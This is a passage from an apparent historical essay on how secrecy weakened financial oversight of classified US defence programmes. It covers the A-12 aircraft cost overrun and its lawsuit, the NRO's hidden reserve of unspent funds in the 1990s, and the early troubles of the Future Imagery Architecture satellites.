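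The rules of D'Angelo's office made this easier for Elberfeld. She had to put the lowest defensible estimate in her formal report and could offer the figures she believed only as alternatives. Her supervisor told investigators that the practice gave a program manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program". She complained to the supervisor several times that Elberfeld was ignoring her, but as far as she could tell, nothing happened. Elberfeld said other information led him to expect the companies' performance to improve. Investigators also accepted his claim that he had forcefully told his superiors about major challenges in the program.

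This warning went no further than two people in the program office, both with full access, so secrecy had little to do with it. Secrecy was more of an obstacle for Tom Hafer, a budget analyst for the Pentagon's comptroller. He visited McDonnell Douglas in August 1989 and found that production had not begun and that the company had completed less than half of the tooling. He sent the A-12 office about six pages of questions. The office refused to send written answers because the A-12 was a special access program. He had to read them at the office and could not take notes. D'Angelo showed him cost data but had orders not to discuss it. When he told her his conclusion, she nodded slightly.

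Hafer still came close to the truth, forecasting in a draft budget paper that the contract would finish at least $500 million over the ceiling. The Department of Defense Inspector General describes the delay in that draft as one year, while IMA and Air & Space Forces Magazine put it at two. The comptroller withdrew the paper before it reached the Deputy Secretary of Defense because the Secretary of the Navy and the Pentagon's head of acquisition, John Betti, disagreed with it. Restrictions on Hafer's access made the paper harder to write and probably easier to attack, but the officials whose objections stopped it were entitled to see everything about the aircraft.

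A third group of analysts, who prepared independent cost estimates for the Secretary of Defense, looked at the A-12 in early 1990. The Navy told D'Angelo to give them only the official figures. One of the analysts, Jo Ann Vines, asked whether other estimates existed. D'Angelo said yes but did not offer them, and Vines did not ask to see them. When the team visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth, security rules required them to leave their notes with the company, which would review them and send them on. The company lost one set and then decided that the lost notes had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General found that this procedure appeared to follow the rules, which is worse than if it had broken them, because the rules gave a company control over the notes of the people checking it.

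### One day with the cost reports

In December 1989, as the threat from the Soviet bloc receded, Cheney ordered a review of four large aircraft programs, including the A-12 and the B-2. Donald Yockey, Betti's deputy, wanted to know the cost and schedule of each. Gary Christle's office would normally have told him. It had analysed the cost reports of large defence contracts since the 1970s and often found problems before the armed services admitted them, but it had been unable to do this for the A-12. "Routine oversight was denied because the program was highly classified," wrote Abba, who worked for Christle.

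Every quarter, the Navy sent copies of the A-12's monthly cost reports to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where staff kept them under special access rules. Christle's analysts could not read them until Yockey arranged access on 26 March 1990. One analyst read them that day and told Christle that the contract was a disaster. Christle then got access himself, checked the analyst's work, and by the next day had reported that the cost would exceed the contract's ceiling by at least $1 billion.

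He could be that quick because the calculation is simple. Christensen (1999) works through the A-12's figures for April 1990 in *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion*. The companies had planned to finish $2,080 million worth of work by then. They had finished $1,491 million worth and spent $1,950 million on it, so each dollar had bought about 76 cents' worth of planned work. If the remaining work went the same way, the estimate at completion would be $5,292 million, $515 million over the ceiling. A more pessimistic formula that also accounts for the delay gives $6,612 million, about $1.8 billion over. Christle's estimate is between these two figures.

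The companies forecast a final cost of $4,400 million. They had already overrun the budget for the finished work by $459 million but predicted a final overrun of only $354 million, which meant doing the remaining work for $105 million less than budgeted. The aircraft was about 37 percent complete, and according to Christensen, defence contracts almost never recover from an overrun once they are a fifth of the way through. Someone who knew that could have rejected the companies' forecast without knowing anything about stealth.

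### From the warning to the cancellation

Cheney heard about the new estimate within days. Christle's superior mentioned it to him at briefings on 28 March and 5 April, speaking of "a few hundred million over ceiling" at the first and $1 billion at the second. Nobody discussed it at length at either briefing. Betti, who heard the full analysis on 4 April, told investigators he had not treated it as a warning because it was so far from the other figures he had. He thought Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. The Navy officials whom Christle briefed found his analysis compelling but also noted how recently he had gained access.

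Secrecy therefore weakened Christle's warning even after he was allowed to give it. If the program had been open, his office would have followed it for years, and nobody could have called him a newcomer to it.

Christle had asked for D'Angelo, whose latest analysis agreed with his, to attend his briefing of Elberfeld, but someone kept her out. She believed that Elberfeld had asked for her exclusion, which he denied. On 18 April Christle presented his estimate to Gerald Cann, the Navy's head of acquisition, but only as an example of the method behind it, earned value. Cann said he wanted to learn more about the method, and the meeting moved on to whether the Navy could buy its first production aircraft.

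When Betti asked the companies about the cost, the chief executive of General Dynamics told him on 13 April that it might pass the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, and that the companies could absorb the excess. McDonnell Douglas still expected to finish under the ceiling. Four days later Betti wrote to Cheney that the A-12 was the only one of the four aircraft with a cost or schedule risk, but he left out his own staff's estimate. On 26 April Cheney told the House Armed Services Committee that the program appeared "to be reasonably well-handled at this point". He cut the Navy's planned purchase from 858 aircraft to 620 because of tight budgets.

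The program office may have learned of the cost problem the day before Cheney testified. On 10 May Elberfeld briefed his superiors that the companies had acknowledged on 25 April that they were "at or over ceiling", but he later wrote to investigators that they first admitted on 4 May that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to give Cann a candid account, but his superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, objected: "I'm not going to take a problem to [Cann] without a solution". Elberfeld's talking points shrank to two pages and then to one, and Calvert finally told him not to bring them. On 31 May the Navy ordered six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. On 1 June the companies announced that the first flight would be delayed, that the overrun was larger than they could absorb, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

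For the rest of the year, the companies asked the Navy to change the contract so the government would bear more of the cost. They were spending $120 million to $150 million a month. By December, the companies expected to finish for $5.4 billion. The Navy expected $7.5 billion, assuming each remaining dollar would buy 44 cents' worth of planned work. The Secretary's independent estimators suggested $10.6 billion, including the government's own costs, though under other assumptions their estimates ranged from $9.5 billion to $17.4 billion. The Navy objected that the $10.6 billion estimate assumed a sudden collapse in efficiency, to 31 cents' worth of work for each dollar.

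Cheney met his senior officials on Saturday, 5 January 1991. The Secretary of the Navy, Lawrence Garrett, argued for a rescue. Cheney's spokesman said that whenever Cheney asked how much this would add to the cost, he was told that no one could be sure. Cheney decided not to ask Congress for money to bail out the companies. On Monday the Navy terminated the contract for default, meaning it held that the companies had broken their obligations and that it owed them nothing more.

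### How far secrecy was to blame

The Navy's inquiry concluded that the existing controls, properly used, were enough to reveal the nature and size of the problem, but that officials had not used them properly. Garrett had ordered the inquiry in July 1990 under Chester Paul Beach, the Navy's second most senior lawyer, whose team collected about 9,000 documents and interviewed 60 people. It faulted Elberfeld, Calvert and the companies, along with the admiral who ran the Naval Air Systems Command. It also faulted government contract officers and auditors at the two plants, who had the cost reports and the authority to cut payments but failed to compare the money going out with the work getting done. Garrett censured and reassigned two officers and asked a third to retire early.

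The Beach report's findings were not fully independent. Beach reported to Garrett and concluded that Garrett had neither known of further large cost increases nor had reason to expect them, although the previous autumn Garrett had opposed the comptroller's paper forecasting a $500 million overrun. Christle, one of the witnesses, served on the inquiry team and drafted its recommendations on cost analysis. The Department of Defense Inspector General, whose office was outside the Navy, nevertheless judged the report accurate.

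The two inquiries disagreed about Betti. Beach's team thought he had acted appropriately. The Inspector General found that he had accepted general assurances without making the Navy or the companies show where Christle was wrong. She acknowledged that nobody could have reconciled the figures in the few days before the 5 April briefing, but three more weeks passed before Cheney testified. Betti resigned in December. Abba thought this was unjust, since Betti had done more than any predecessor to make cost matter in Pentagon decisions, and Christle himself had advised him to wait before calling the companies. But Abba accepted that Betti's staff had given him every chance to act.

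Optimism of this kind was common in all kinds of programs. Beach described an "abiding cultural problem" across all the armed services, in which program managers did not always tolerate accurate forecasts that might cost them their funding. Christensen (1994), in *Cost overrun optimism*, compared forecast overruns with actual ones and found that both contractors and government officials were too optimistic throughout the lives of the contracts he studied. This was true for the Army, Navy and Air Force, on both development and production contracts.

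The A-12's overrun was unusually large. Christensen and Templin (2002), in *EAC Evaluation Methods*, examined 147 defence contracts that finished before the end of 1991. On average, costs exceeded the budget for finished work by 1.7 percent when the contracts were one-fifth complete and by 6.5 percent at the end. By the same measure, the A-12 was already 31 percent over in April 1990. Unproven technology and a low target price may account for most of the difference. Still, the overrun should have stood out to any analyst who compared many contracts, but the access rules kept those analysts away from the program.

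Beach's finding about the controls is therefore weaker evidence that secrecy was not to blame than it first appears. He showed that the people who already had access could have caught the problem, but most of them had a reason not to press it because their careers or budgets depended on the aircraft. According to congressional investigators, Hafer and D'Angelo, who did press it, received lower performance ratings afterwards. Christle's office had no stake in the A-12. Beach's team seems to have seen the gap, since it recommended that the Pentagon fix shortfalls in oversight caused by security requirements. Air & Space Forces Magazine listed excessive secrecy as one of four causes of the failure, because it had kept out officials working for Cheney and Garrett and had led people to pass on information orally instead of in writing.

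The companies' spending gives a rough idea of how much earlier access might have saved. They had spent $1.95 billion by April 1990 and $3.88 billion by the cancellation, according to the Supreme Court's later opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, though the two sums may not cover exactly the same costs. Even at the monthly rate the Court gives for late 1990, the companies spent more than $1.1 billion in the nine months after Christle's warning. Secrecy cannot explain that spending, because Cheney and Betti had both heard the estimate and had the authority to demand an answer.

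The case against secrecy is stronger for the period before March 1990, though it rests on a guess about how officials would have behaved. With routine access, Christle could have raised the alarm in the summer of 1989, when D'Angelo was forecasting an overrun of $200 million beyond the ceiling. Cancellation would have been unlikely then, because the companies could probably have absorbed that sum. By the autumn, when Hafer's figure was $500 million, a second forecast from an experienced office would have been much harder to withdraw. An independent check might have led Cheney to question the program during his review, several months earlier and before several hundred million dollars more was spent, but it would not have saved most of the money.

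### Overpayments and two sets of accounts

The government paid the companies 80 percent of their costs each month as progress payments. Federal rules require smaller payments when a contract's forecast cost passes its ceiling, so that the government does not finance the contractor's loss. Admitting an overrun would therefore have reduced the companies' payments while their managers were pressing for cash, and Beach thought this gave them a motive to be optimistic about costs.

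Auditors found that McDonnell Douglas had prepared higher cost forecasts on 5 April and 29 May 1990, both showing a loss, but had not used them in its payment requests. General Dynamics, which submitted the team's requests, had not used an accurate forecast either. As a result, the government had overpaid the two companies by $227 million, of which $174 million was excess billing and the rest came from a related adjustment. The auditors referred the matter to criminal investigators. The Navy replied that it had recovered the full $227 million by making no payment in August 1990 and reducing the next three. If so, the overpayment was an improper loan that cost the government about $4 million in interest and did not add to the final loss.

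The companies also reported different losses to their shareholders. They had agreed to split profits and losses equally, but for the quarter to June 1990 General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the A-12 and McDonnell Douglas reported none. General Dynamics expected the team to finish $800 million over the ceiling and recorded its half of that overrun. It also recorded $26 million for expected losses on the first production aircraft and cancelled $24 million of profit recorded earlier. McDonnell Douglas cut about $390 million from the forecast for its own share of the work, counting on layoffs and other savings. It offset the remaining loss with money it hoped to win from the Navy through claims it had not yet filed.

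The Inspector General thought that McDonnell Douglas should have reported a potential loss, and called the company's planned savings vague and unsupported. The company had warned in its filings that the contract could become unprofitable. It also argued that a Navy termination for default would not stand and that it could recover its costs.

Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, noticed the mismatch and asked the Inspector General to explain it. Although he was outside the program, he could ask because securities law had forced two public companies to disclose something about a secret aircraft. But he asked in October, four months after the companies had admitted the overrun to the Navy, so his question came too late to be a warning.

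### Why both $2.7 billion and $5 billion circulate

The government paid the companies $2.68 billion. According to GAO, the Navy paid $1.33 billion of this for six design and management reviews that it had accepted as complete, and received data that filled about 125 file drawers. The other $1.35 billion went to unfinished work, including parts, tools and partly built structures. The Navy had a claim on this material but did not want it, because most of it was useless for any other aircraft. It demanded the $1.35 billion back instead.

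The larger figure appears in the title of Stevenson's book *The $5 Billion Misunderstanding* (2001). Stevenson accused the Navy of mismanagement and of ignoring the law on when it may sign contracts. The closest documented sum is the contract's $4.8 billion ceiling, so the $5 billion is probably that ceiling, rounded up, and not an amount anyone spent. After the cancellation, the Navy asked to move almost $2 billion of unspent A-12 money to other uses, mainly other aircraft. Adding that to the $2.7 billion also gives a total near $5 billion, about $4.7 billion, but the government had not lost the unspent part.

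Neither total includes all the money spent on the aircraft. The companies spent $3.88 billion, of which $1.2 billion was their own money and about $2.7 billion came from the government. By coincidence, the Navy also expected the finished contract to exceed its ceiling by $2.7 billion, so the forecast is easily mistaken for the payment when the figure appears without an explanation.

### The lawsuit over who was at fault

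General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas sued to overturn the default. If they won, they could keep the $1.35 billion and claim more. They argued in part that secrecy had helped cause the failure. The government had learned how to design and build stealth aircraft from the F-117 and the B-2, which other companies had made. Federal courts had recognised a rule that the government must not withhold information that is vital to a contractor's work and hard for the contractor to discover. The companies said that the government had withheld such information on the A-12 and that this excused their default.

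If the two companies were right, one part of the government paid them to rediscover what another part already knew, so secrecy compartments did more damage to the A-12 than anything that happened to Hafer or Christle. But the companies had an obvious interest in making this claim, and they had bid for a stealth aircraft knowing that they had not built the earlier ones.

To test the claim, lawyers needed to know what the government had known. The government gave ten members of the companies' legal team access to the F-117 and B-2 programs, and four of them saw even the most sensitive parts. In March 1993 a former Navy official, answering questions under oath, revealed military secrets that neither side's lawyers were allowed to know. Copies of the testimony circulated for a month before security officials noticed. A similar disclosure followed in July. The acting Secretary of the Air Force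 then warned that even innocuous questions could expose covert programs, and the Court of Federal Claims stopped the inquiry into what the government knew. The judge thought each side had enough evidence for a persuasive case, but that a ruling without the hidden facts "would be a sham".

In 1996 the claims court treated the cancellation as one made for the government's convenience and awarded the companies $1.2 billion, roughly what they had spent beyond the government's payments. An appeals court reversed that decision. In 2001 Abba, by then retired, testified as an expert for the government that the companies had been failing to make progress and that the overrun was worse than anyone had known. The judge called his testimony "very persuasive" and found for the government. The cost reports could show that the companies were late and over budget, but not whether the government's silence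 about stealth had contributed. The appeals court reversed that judgment too, but in 2009 it upheld a later finding of default. With interest, the companies might then have had to repay $3 billion, according to AJOT's *Boeing, General Dynamics reach 400 mln A-12 settlement with Navy*.

In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously set that result aside in *General Dynamics v. United States*. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a court cannot enforce the government's claim when state secrets prevent it from hearing a plausible defence. Instead, it should leave both sides with the money and property they had on the day they filed suit. The companies would keep the $1.35 billion and the government would not owe the $1.2 billion, an outcome Scalia called "rough, very rough, equity". He also pointed out how hard it is to litigate around a secret, since the government's continued refusal to answer questions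 after it opened the F-117 and B-2 files suggested that it had other stealth programs at the time.

The Court left open whether the government had any duty to share highly classified knowledge. The parties settled in 2014, before anyone decided that question. General Dynamics gave the Navy a credit of about $200 million towards a destroyer. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, supplied three EA-18G electronic attack jets and a credit on another contract, together worth about $200 million. The government paid nothing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running "A-12" Litigation*. At one point about 60 lawyers were working on the case full-time, and the two sides went through millions of documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit filed in '91 over aircraft settled* (2014).

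The settlement reduced the government's loss on the contract to about $2.3 billion and raised the companies' to about $1.6 billion, not counting inflation and legal fees. After five trials and three appeals, no court had decided how much of the overrun the government could have prevented by telling the companies what it already knew about stealth.

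## How the NRO accumulated billions in unspent money

In 1995, while the A-12 lawsuit was in the courts, Congress discovered that the NRO had accumulated billions of dollars in unspent money, though at first nobody could say how many billions.

The NRO built up unspent money through forward funding, which means keeping money that Congress appropriated for one year and using it in later years. Suppose Congress gives a satellite program $500 million a year and the program spends $400 million. It has $100 million left after the first year and $500 million after five. That balance would cover the program's usual spending in the sixth year without a new appropriation, but if Congress did not know about the balance, it would probably appropriate another $500 million.

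A large balance does not prove that Congress gave a program too much. If the program is running late, it will still need the $500 million to pay its contractors. If its satellites last longer than expected and it never has to replace them, the money is surplus. Someone has to compare the balance with the program's plans to tell which is the case.

### Why satellite managers wanted reserves

The Pentagon normally had to ask Congress for the full price of a weapon before buying it, but the NRO asked only for what its contracts would need in the coming year, a method called incremental funding. The House Appropriations Committee's *Review of National Reconnaissance Program* (1977), which the government kept secret until 2025, covers the arguments for and against this method. NRO officials told congressional investigators that it made it easier to adjust when a launch failed or a decision came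 late. It also kept yearly spending even, which helped to hide what the agency was doing. Some caution was justified, since only 238 of the NRO's 291 launches had completed their entire missions. Critics replied that a program could begin with a small first payment before anyone had considered its eventual cost.

A one-year budget request should leave little money unspent, but plans changed during the year. For 1977, the NRO requested $132.3 million for GAMBIT, a satellite that took detailed photographs, and Congress cut the request by $5 million. The NRO then found that it needed only $115.8 million, which left $11.5 million. Forward funding did no harm when managers handled it as they did here, by telling the committee and asking permission before using the savings on another satellite system.

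By the early 1990s, budgets were falling, which gave managers another reason to hold on to money. Reserves let them keep satellites in orbit and launches on schedule when technical problems caused delays. Laurie (2001), in *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office*, reports that NRO officials thought the practice saved taxpayers money. Laurie wrote this history for the NRO and is sympathetic to its managers, but also lists cancelled programs and cost estimates that had been too high among the sources of the surplus.

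Some of the surplus built up because satellites lasted longer than the NRO had budgeted for. Larry Combest, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told the House in 1996 that Congress had paid for new satellites that the NRO turned out not to need yet because the old ones had worked so well. Satellite lifetimes had been rising since the early 1960s. Imaging satellites lasted about two days on average in 1962, and by 1976 one type lasted 154 days.

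### Why nobody added up the balances

The NRO's old Air Force, CIA and Navy programs each kept their own accounts, and secrecy hid those accounts from the other programs as well as from outsiders. Only someone at headquarters could have added up the balances. According to Laurie, the programs did not routinely report them to the comptroller there, so the NRO's leaders did not know the total.

The House investigators had noticed the weakness 18 years earlier. In 1977 the comptroller had two assistants, and headquarters did not normally challenge the programs' figures. The NRO's forecasts of leftover money were unreliable. In one budget book it predicted that it would carry nothing into the next year, and it later had to raise the figure. The investigators blamed optimism, since managers who overestimate how much work they will finish also overestimate how much they will spend. They found no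 sign that the NRO was deliberately misleading Congress, and they praised its budget books as lucid. But they found that GAO had never fully audited the agency, although the NRO had implied in one of those books that GAO conducted regular reviews.

They recommended that the NRO give the committee an updated balance each year, just before the committee decided on the budget. If the NRO had done this accurately, billions of dollars could hardly have built up unnoticed. Because of its secrecy, their report had only 15 numbered copies, so the staff who handled NRO budgets in the 1990s may never have seen it.

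Secrecy explains why the programs kept separate accounts, but it does less to explain why they still did so in 1995. The NRO had merged its programs in 1992 and was bringing their staff together on one site, but it did not merge their accounting systems at the same time, which was an ordinary failure of management. Before 1995, the White House budget office, the Secretary of Defense's office and the CIA director's staff also did not seriously review how the intelligence agencies were spending their budgets, although all three had officials who could have obtained access.

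### From $1 billion to $4 billion

Congress began examining the NRO's finances more closely in 1994, after a dispute over the cost of its new headquarters. By September 1995, the Los Angeles Times had reported the unspent money in *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund*. One congressional aide put the total as high as $1.7 billion, while others thought it might be less than $1 billion. John Deutch, who had become CIA director that year, told the newspaper that Congress had paid in advance for satellites that took several years to build, and that money had built up when work on the contracts ran slower than planned. He ordered a review of the NRO's spending and appointed a new chief financial officer for the agency.

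Estimates of the NRO's unspent money rose as its accountants found more of what it already held. In January 1996 the New York Times reported that the NRO had lost track of more than $2 billion. Further work on the accounts raised the figure to $3.7 billion, and later reports put it at $3.8 billion or about $4 billion. Representative Barney Frank complained that the surplus had doubled after Congress passed a law to limit it, but the $3.7 billion was the balance on 30 September 1995, three months before that law took effect.

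On the NRO's budget of about $6.5 billion a year, $3.7 billion would have paid for nearly seven months of the agency's work.

In early 1996 the government took $820 million of the unspent money to pay for US troops helping to enforce a peace agreement in Bosnia. Laurie attributes the transfer to Congress, while Aviation Week's *Senate panel sees NRO forward funding larger than expected* describes it as the Defense Department's decision. Both may be right, because the department needs a vote of Congress to cancel an appropriation. Congress had already cut $1.2 billion from the NRO's budget to offset the unspent money, so the two steps together removed about $2 billion.

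Congress also restricted future balances. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and three colleagues proposed in *Specter (and Others) Amendment No. 2882* (1995) that, from fiscal year 1997, the NRO could carry over only enough money for one month's work, about $540 million. Congress included a section on the agency's finances in the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1996* (1996), and Combest told the House that the final law kept the one-month limit. In April, the White House sent Congress a report on the steps it was taking to reduce the balances, which Clinton (1996) described in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on the Intelligence Community Budget*.

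### Deutch's testimony and the dismissals

On 22 February 1996, five months after newspapers began printing estimates of the NRO's surplus, Specter asked Deutch at a public hearing why Americans should not know how large it was. Deutch replied that the figure would mislead people who did not know the size of the whole budget, and that the budget had to stay secret because a rival could use its yearly changes to estimate how many satellites the United States was launching. Specter objected that, by this reasoning, Deutch could not tell the public anything. The transcript is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (1996).

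Deutch's concern about the budget was reasonable, because a country that knows how many satellites are overhead, and where they are, can hide things from them. But he did not explain how a rival could work out the number of satellites from an unspent balance, which depended on late contracts and cancelled programs as well as launches. He agreed with Specter that secrecy "cannot be used as a cover for poor management", and by the end of the exchange he was willing to discuss making more of the financial information public.

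He also surprised the committee by testifying that the NRO had reported the balances to Congress every year. He faulted the agency for continuing to ask for new money as if the old money did not exist. His testimony about the reporting conflicts with Laurie, who found that the NRO had not routinely shared the information with the committees. It also conflicts with a January statement by Specter's committee that the agency's management was so bad that "they didn't even realize" the agency had too much money.

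The 1977 review suggests a way to reconcile these accounts. The NRO's budget books then included a forecast of leftover money, but it was often too low. If the practice continued, Congress could have received a figure every year without learning how much the NRO had. Legislators would then share some of the blame, since the investigators had told one of their committees that such figures were unreliable.

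Deutch had his own reasons to blame the NRO. He had been Deputy Secretary of Defense before he moved to the CIA, and both jobs gave him some responsibility for the NRO. He first testified that the NRO had not reported the balances to the Deputy Secretary, then corrected himself: "We certainly did not see them. We did not act on them."

Specter asked whether any top NRO official had lost their job, and Deutch said no. Four days later, he and Defense Secretary William Perry dismissed the director, Jeffrey Harris, and the deputy director, Jimmie Hill. According to Lewthwaite's *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office*, they said the agency had to improve its management and restore its credibility. Nobody accused either man of fraud, and both were to get other jobs in the intelligence agencies. Hill had been deputy director since 1982. Harris had become director only in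 1994, and by Laurie's account the money had been building up since 1991, so he had inherited much of the problem.

### What the inspectors found

A team from the Pentagon and the CIA spent the last three months of 1995 inspecting the NRO. They interviewed staff, sent questionnaires to 1,000 of them and received about 650 replies. The Department of Defense and CIA Inspectors General's *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996) concluded that the agency managed its satellites well but that its senior officials were lax about everything that supported the satellites. The inspectors summed up the attitude of its staff as "It's the mission that's important." The NRO had no program to keep track of its property and was running three different contracting systems.

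The agency's own inspector general might have caught some of these problems but had not provided effective oversight. The inspectors found that the former director had lacked confidence in the inspector general, fearing extra procedures that would burden the agency. The inspector general had not made full use of the available staff and had not always checked whether managers carried out earlier recommendations. The NRO's leaders had kept their internal reviewer weak, and the neglected parts of the agency were the ones in disorder, which is some evidence against the view that small secret organisations work best when reviewers leave them alone.

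The inspectors left forward funding to a separate audit, which Congress had ordered. In his amendment, Specter had asked whether any NRO contract had ever met a problem that required more than 30 days of forward funding. If none had, the managers had little excuse for keeping seven months' worth in reserve. The government classified the audit's results, and Aviation Week's *Some Vindication* could report only that the investigators had recommended several changes.

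### Whether the money was wasted

No investigation found that anyone had stolen the money, though legislators and newspapers called it a slush fund. Senator Bob Kerrey, the vice chairman of Specter's committee, said "that no funds were lost or misspent". The Los Angeles Times reported that some congressional staff believed part of the money had gone into the new headquarters, but that money would have paid for a building the NRO used.

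Idle money of this kind also costs less than it appears to. An appropriation is permission to spend, and the Treasury pays out cash only when bills come due. The NRO therefore did not hold $3.7 billion in cash, and the government had not borrowed that sum to fund it. Congress could take the money back by withdrawing the permission, which it could not do with the money already paid for the A-12.

Other programs bore the main loss. The law limited how much Congress could appropriate each year, so spending authority given to the NRO was unavailable to other agencies. The Senate committee described the result as "lost opportunities". Nobody has calculated what those opportunities were worth. The loss could have been large if the money would otherwise have gone to something urgent, or zero if it would have gone to another program that did not need it.

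Congress also lost some control over spending, because it voted on the NRO's budget in the early 1990s without knowing how much money the agency already had. An agency with a hidden reserve can also continue a project that Congress has refused to fund. Investigators found no sign that the NRO had done this with its satellites, but Congress could not have known that at the time.

Open programs also hold large unspent balances. Representative Norman Dicks pointed out that when Congress pays the full price of an aircraft carrier in advance, most of the money stays unspent for years. Budget analysts can look up that balance and compare it with the building schedule. The NRO's balances were unusual because outsiders could not see them and insiders did not total them. This is fairly strong evidence that secrecy contributed to the buildup, though the failure of officials with access to ask about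 the money was just as important.

Congress may also have taken back too much, as Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, later told reporters, according to Aviation Week's *Depletion of NRO's budget may have gone too far, Kaminski says*. Dicks expected that Congress would eventually have to replace some of the money because the programs would still need it. If so, part of the apparent saving was only a delay in spending, and the NRO meanwhile had to manage risky satellites without the margin that had protected them. Fitzgerald thought the loss of that margin made later overruns more likely.

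### Audits since the scandal

Keith Hall, who replaced Harris, combined the NRO's accounts into one financial system. Laurie considered the agency a model for the rest of the government by 1999. By 2014 an outside firm, PwC, was auditing the NRO's annual financial statements, and the agency's inspector general was reviewing the firm's work, according to the NRO Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the National Reconnaissance Office Fiscal Year 2014 Financial Statements* (2014). These audits make it much harder for a balance to go uncounted. They do less to prevent an unnecessary balance, because auditors check whether an agency's figures are accurate, not whether it needs the money, so an agency that openly recorded $4 billion in unspent funds could pass.

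The public now has less reason to trust the financial statements that agencies publish. In October 2018 the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which writes the government's accounting rules, issued Statement 56, a rule that lets agencies alter those statements to protect secrets. For example, an agency that spent $300 million on satellites and $200 million on salaries could report $100 million for satellites and $400 million for salaries, since the total would still be $500 million. An agency can also move the figures for one of its parts into another agency's statements, which changes both agencies' totals. The board may allow other kinds of changes in classified interpretations of the rule.

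Every federal agency must print a notice that the rules allow changes to its published financial statements, even if it has made none, so readers cannot tell which statements have been altered. The rule has a sensible purpose, because an accurate line for satellites could reveal the information Deutch wanted to protect. Auditors with access can still examine the real figures, but readers of the published statements can no longer make the kind of check that Weiner made by subtraction in the 1980s.

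Citizens cannot easily get the real figures through the courts either. In the 1970s William Richardson, an insurance adjuster, sued to have the CIA's secret budget declared unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a taxpayer who merely wanted to know where the money went had no right to bring the case, according to Rolling Stone.

The Pentagon as a whole has never passed an audit. Every yearly audit from the first full one, for fiscal year 2018, through fiscal year 2025 ended in a disclaimer, meaning the auditors could not get enough evidence to judge whether the accounts were right. The department's published statements carry the Statement 56 notice, so outsiders cannot reliably use them to compare the accounts of secret programs with those of open ones. Open programs can also have poor records. The Pentagon's inspector general has repeatedly reported that the department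 cannot fully account for the government's spare parts and other property in the F-35 fighter program, whose budget is public.

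## Would the Future Imagery Architecture satellites have failed without secrecy?

In 1999, three years after Deutch and Perry dismissed its two top officials, the NRO chose Boeing to build the Future Imagery Architecture, a new generation of imaging satellites. Some would photograph the ground through large telescopes, and others would use radar, which works at night and through cloud. Lockheed had built almost all US spy satellites for decades, and its defeat stunned the industry. In 2005 the government cancelled the optical satellites before Boeing had launched any. Bruce Carlson, a later director of the NRO, called the program "an incredible waste" in a 2011 interview with Breaking Defense.

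The effect of secrecy is easier to judge for the Future Imagery Architecture satellites than for the A-12, which had no open version to compare it with. In the same years, and under the same purchasing policies, the Air Force was developing SBIRS High, a set of missile-warning satellites with a public budget. One panel of experts with access to secret programs examined both satellite programs.

### How a low bid shaped the program

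The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) had a budget of about $5 billion for the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Death of a spy satellite program* (2007), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Boeing bid well below that. According to the NRO's *Future Imagery Architecture Lessons Learned*, a partly declassified collection of letters, briefings and meeting notes, officials had started with a realistic estimate that fitted under Congress's spending cap. Boeing's price then made the program look as if it had room to spare, and officials gave it more to do without more money.

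The program began with a reserve of $1 billion for unexpected problems. By April 2002, additions to the original plan had used $900 million of it. Jimmie Hill, the deputy director whom Deutch and Perry had dismissed, served on a panel reviewing the program in 2002. He criticized the NRO for also providing too little money in the first three years, when engineers try out risky ideas and can correct mistakes most cheaply.

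The contract gave Boeing a reason not to report overruns, because almost all of its fee depended on finishing at the price it had bid. The NRO concluded that this had made Boeing keep its first estimate long after it was no longer achievable, and had discouraged it from spending its small reserve on early problems. Once the forecast overrun passed 15 percent, Boeing could no longer earn a fee for performance or punctuality either, even though the schedule was by then the NRO's most urgent concern.

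### Handing the engineering to Boeing

In the 1990s the Pentagon followed a policy called acquisition reform, which cut government supervision and relied on contractors' commercial methods to save money. The NRO applied the policy fully to the satellites. It signed the contract before everyone had agreed on what the satellites had to do, and its team lacked the experience to recognise technical problems early. Boeing's engineers often skipped tests of individual parts and waited to test whole assemblies, which saved money at first but made faults harder to trace.

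One contract clause let Boeing save money by giving up some of the satellites' less important abilities, without lowering its price. The government could refuse such trades, but it accepted several. In 2001, for example, Boeing and the NRO settled on a lower orbit than Boeing had proposed, so each picture covered less ground. The satellites also needed more fuel and larger tanks, and the added weight made them slower to turn between targets. As a result, they could photograph much less of a region than the NRO had expected.

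An independent panel led by the aerospace engineer Wanda Austin later interviewed the officials who had chosen Boeing. One panel member told congressional staff that these officials had wanted to believe acquisition reform would work. The NRO eventually called its use of the policy "a bridge too far". In this case the agency had deliberately reduced its own supervision, which counts against Kohler's argument that added oversight caused its decline.

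### Chips, batteries and a telescope

Many of the satellites' circuits needed a new line of Honeywell chips, chosen for their speed and low power use. In 2002 the factory began producing too few usable chips, and by late summer it had stopped all deliveries to the program. Honeywell corrected the fault by March 2003, but some chips also needed two or three redesigns. Meanwhile, Boeing had to halt work at plants that made batteries and power electronics because of poor workmanship and weak manufacturing control. The stoppages delayed deliveries by seven weeks.

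The optical satellites were the most difficult part of the program. Lockheed's existing satellites had used the same basic design since 1976. According to The Space Review's *Gum in the Keyhole*, Boeing had to match their abilities in a smaller, lighter spacecraft that could fly on a smaller rocket. Boeing had little experience with satellite telescopes. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, thought there were so many engineering and management failures that the collapse was "probably overdetermined". If he had to pick one cause, he wrote, it would be demands that exceeded the available money, technology and expertise. Lewis (2007), in *FIA Autopsy*, quotes Heather Wilson, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, who advised aiming for "only one miracle per program".

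### The decision to continue in 2002

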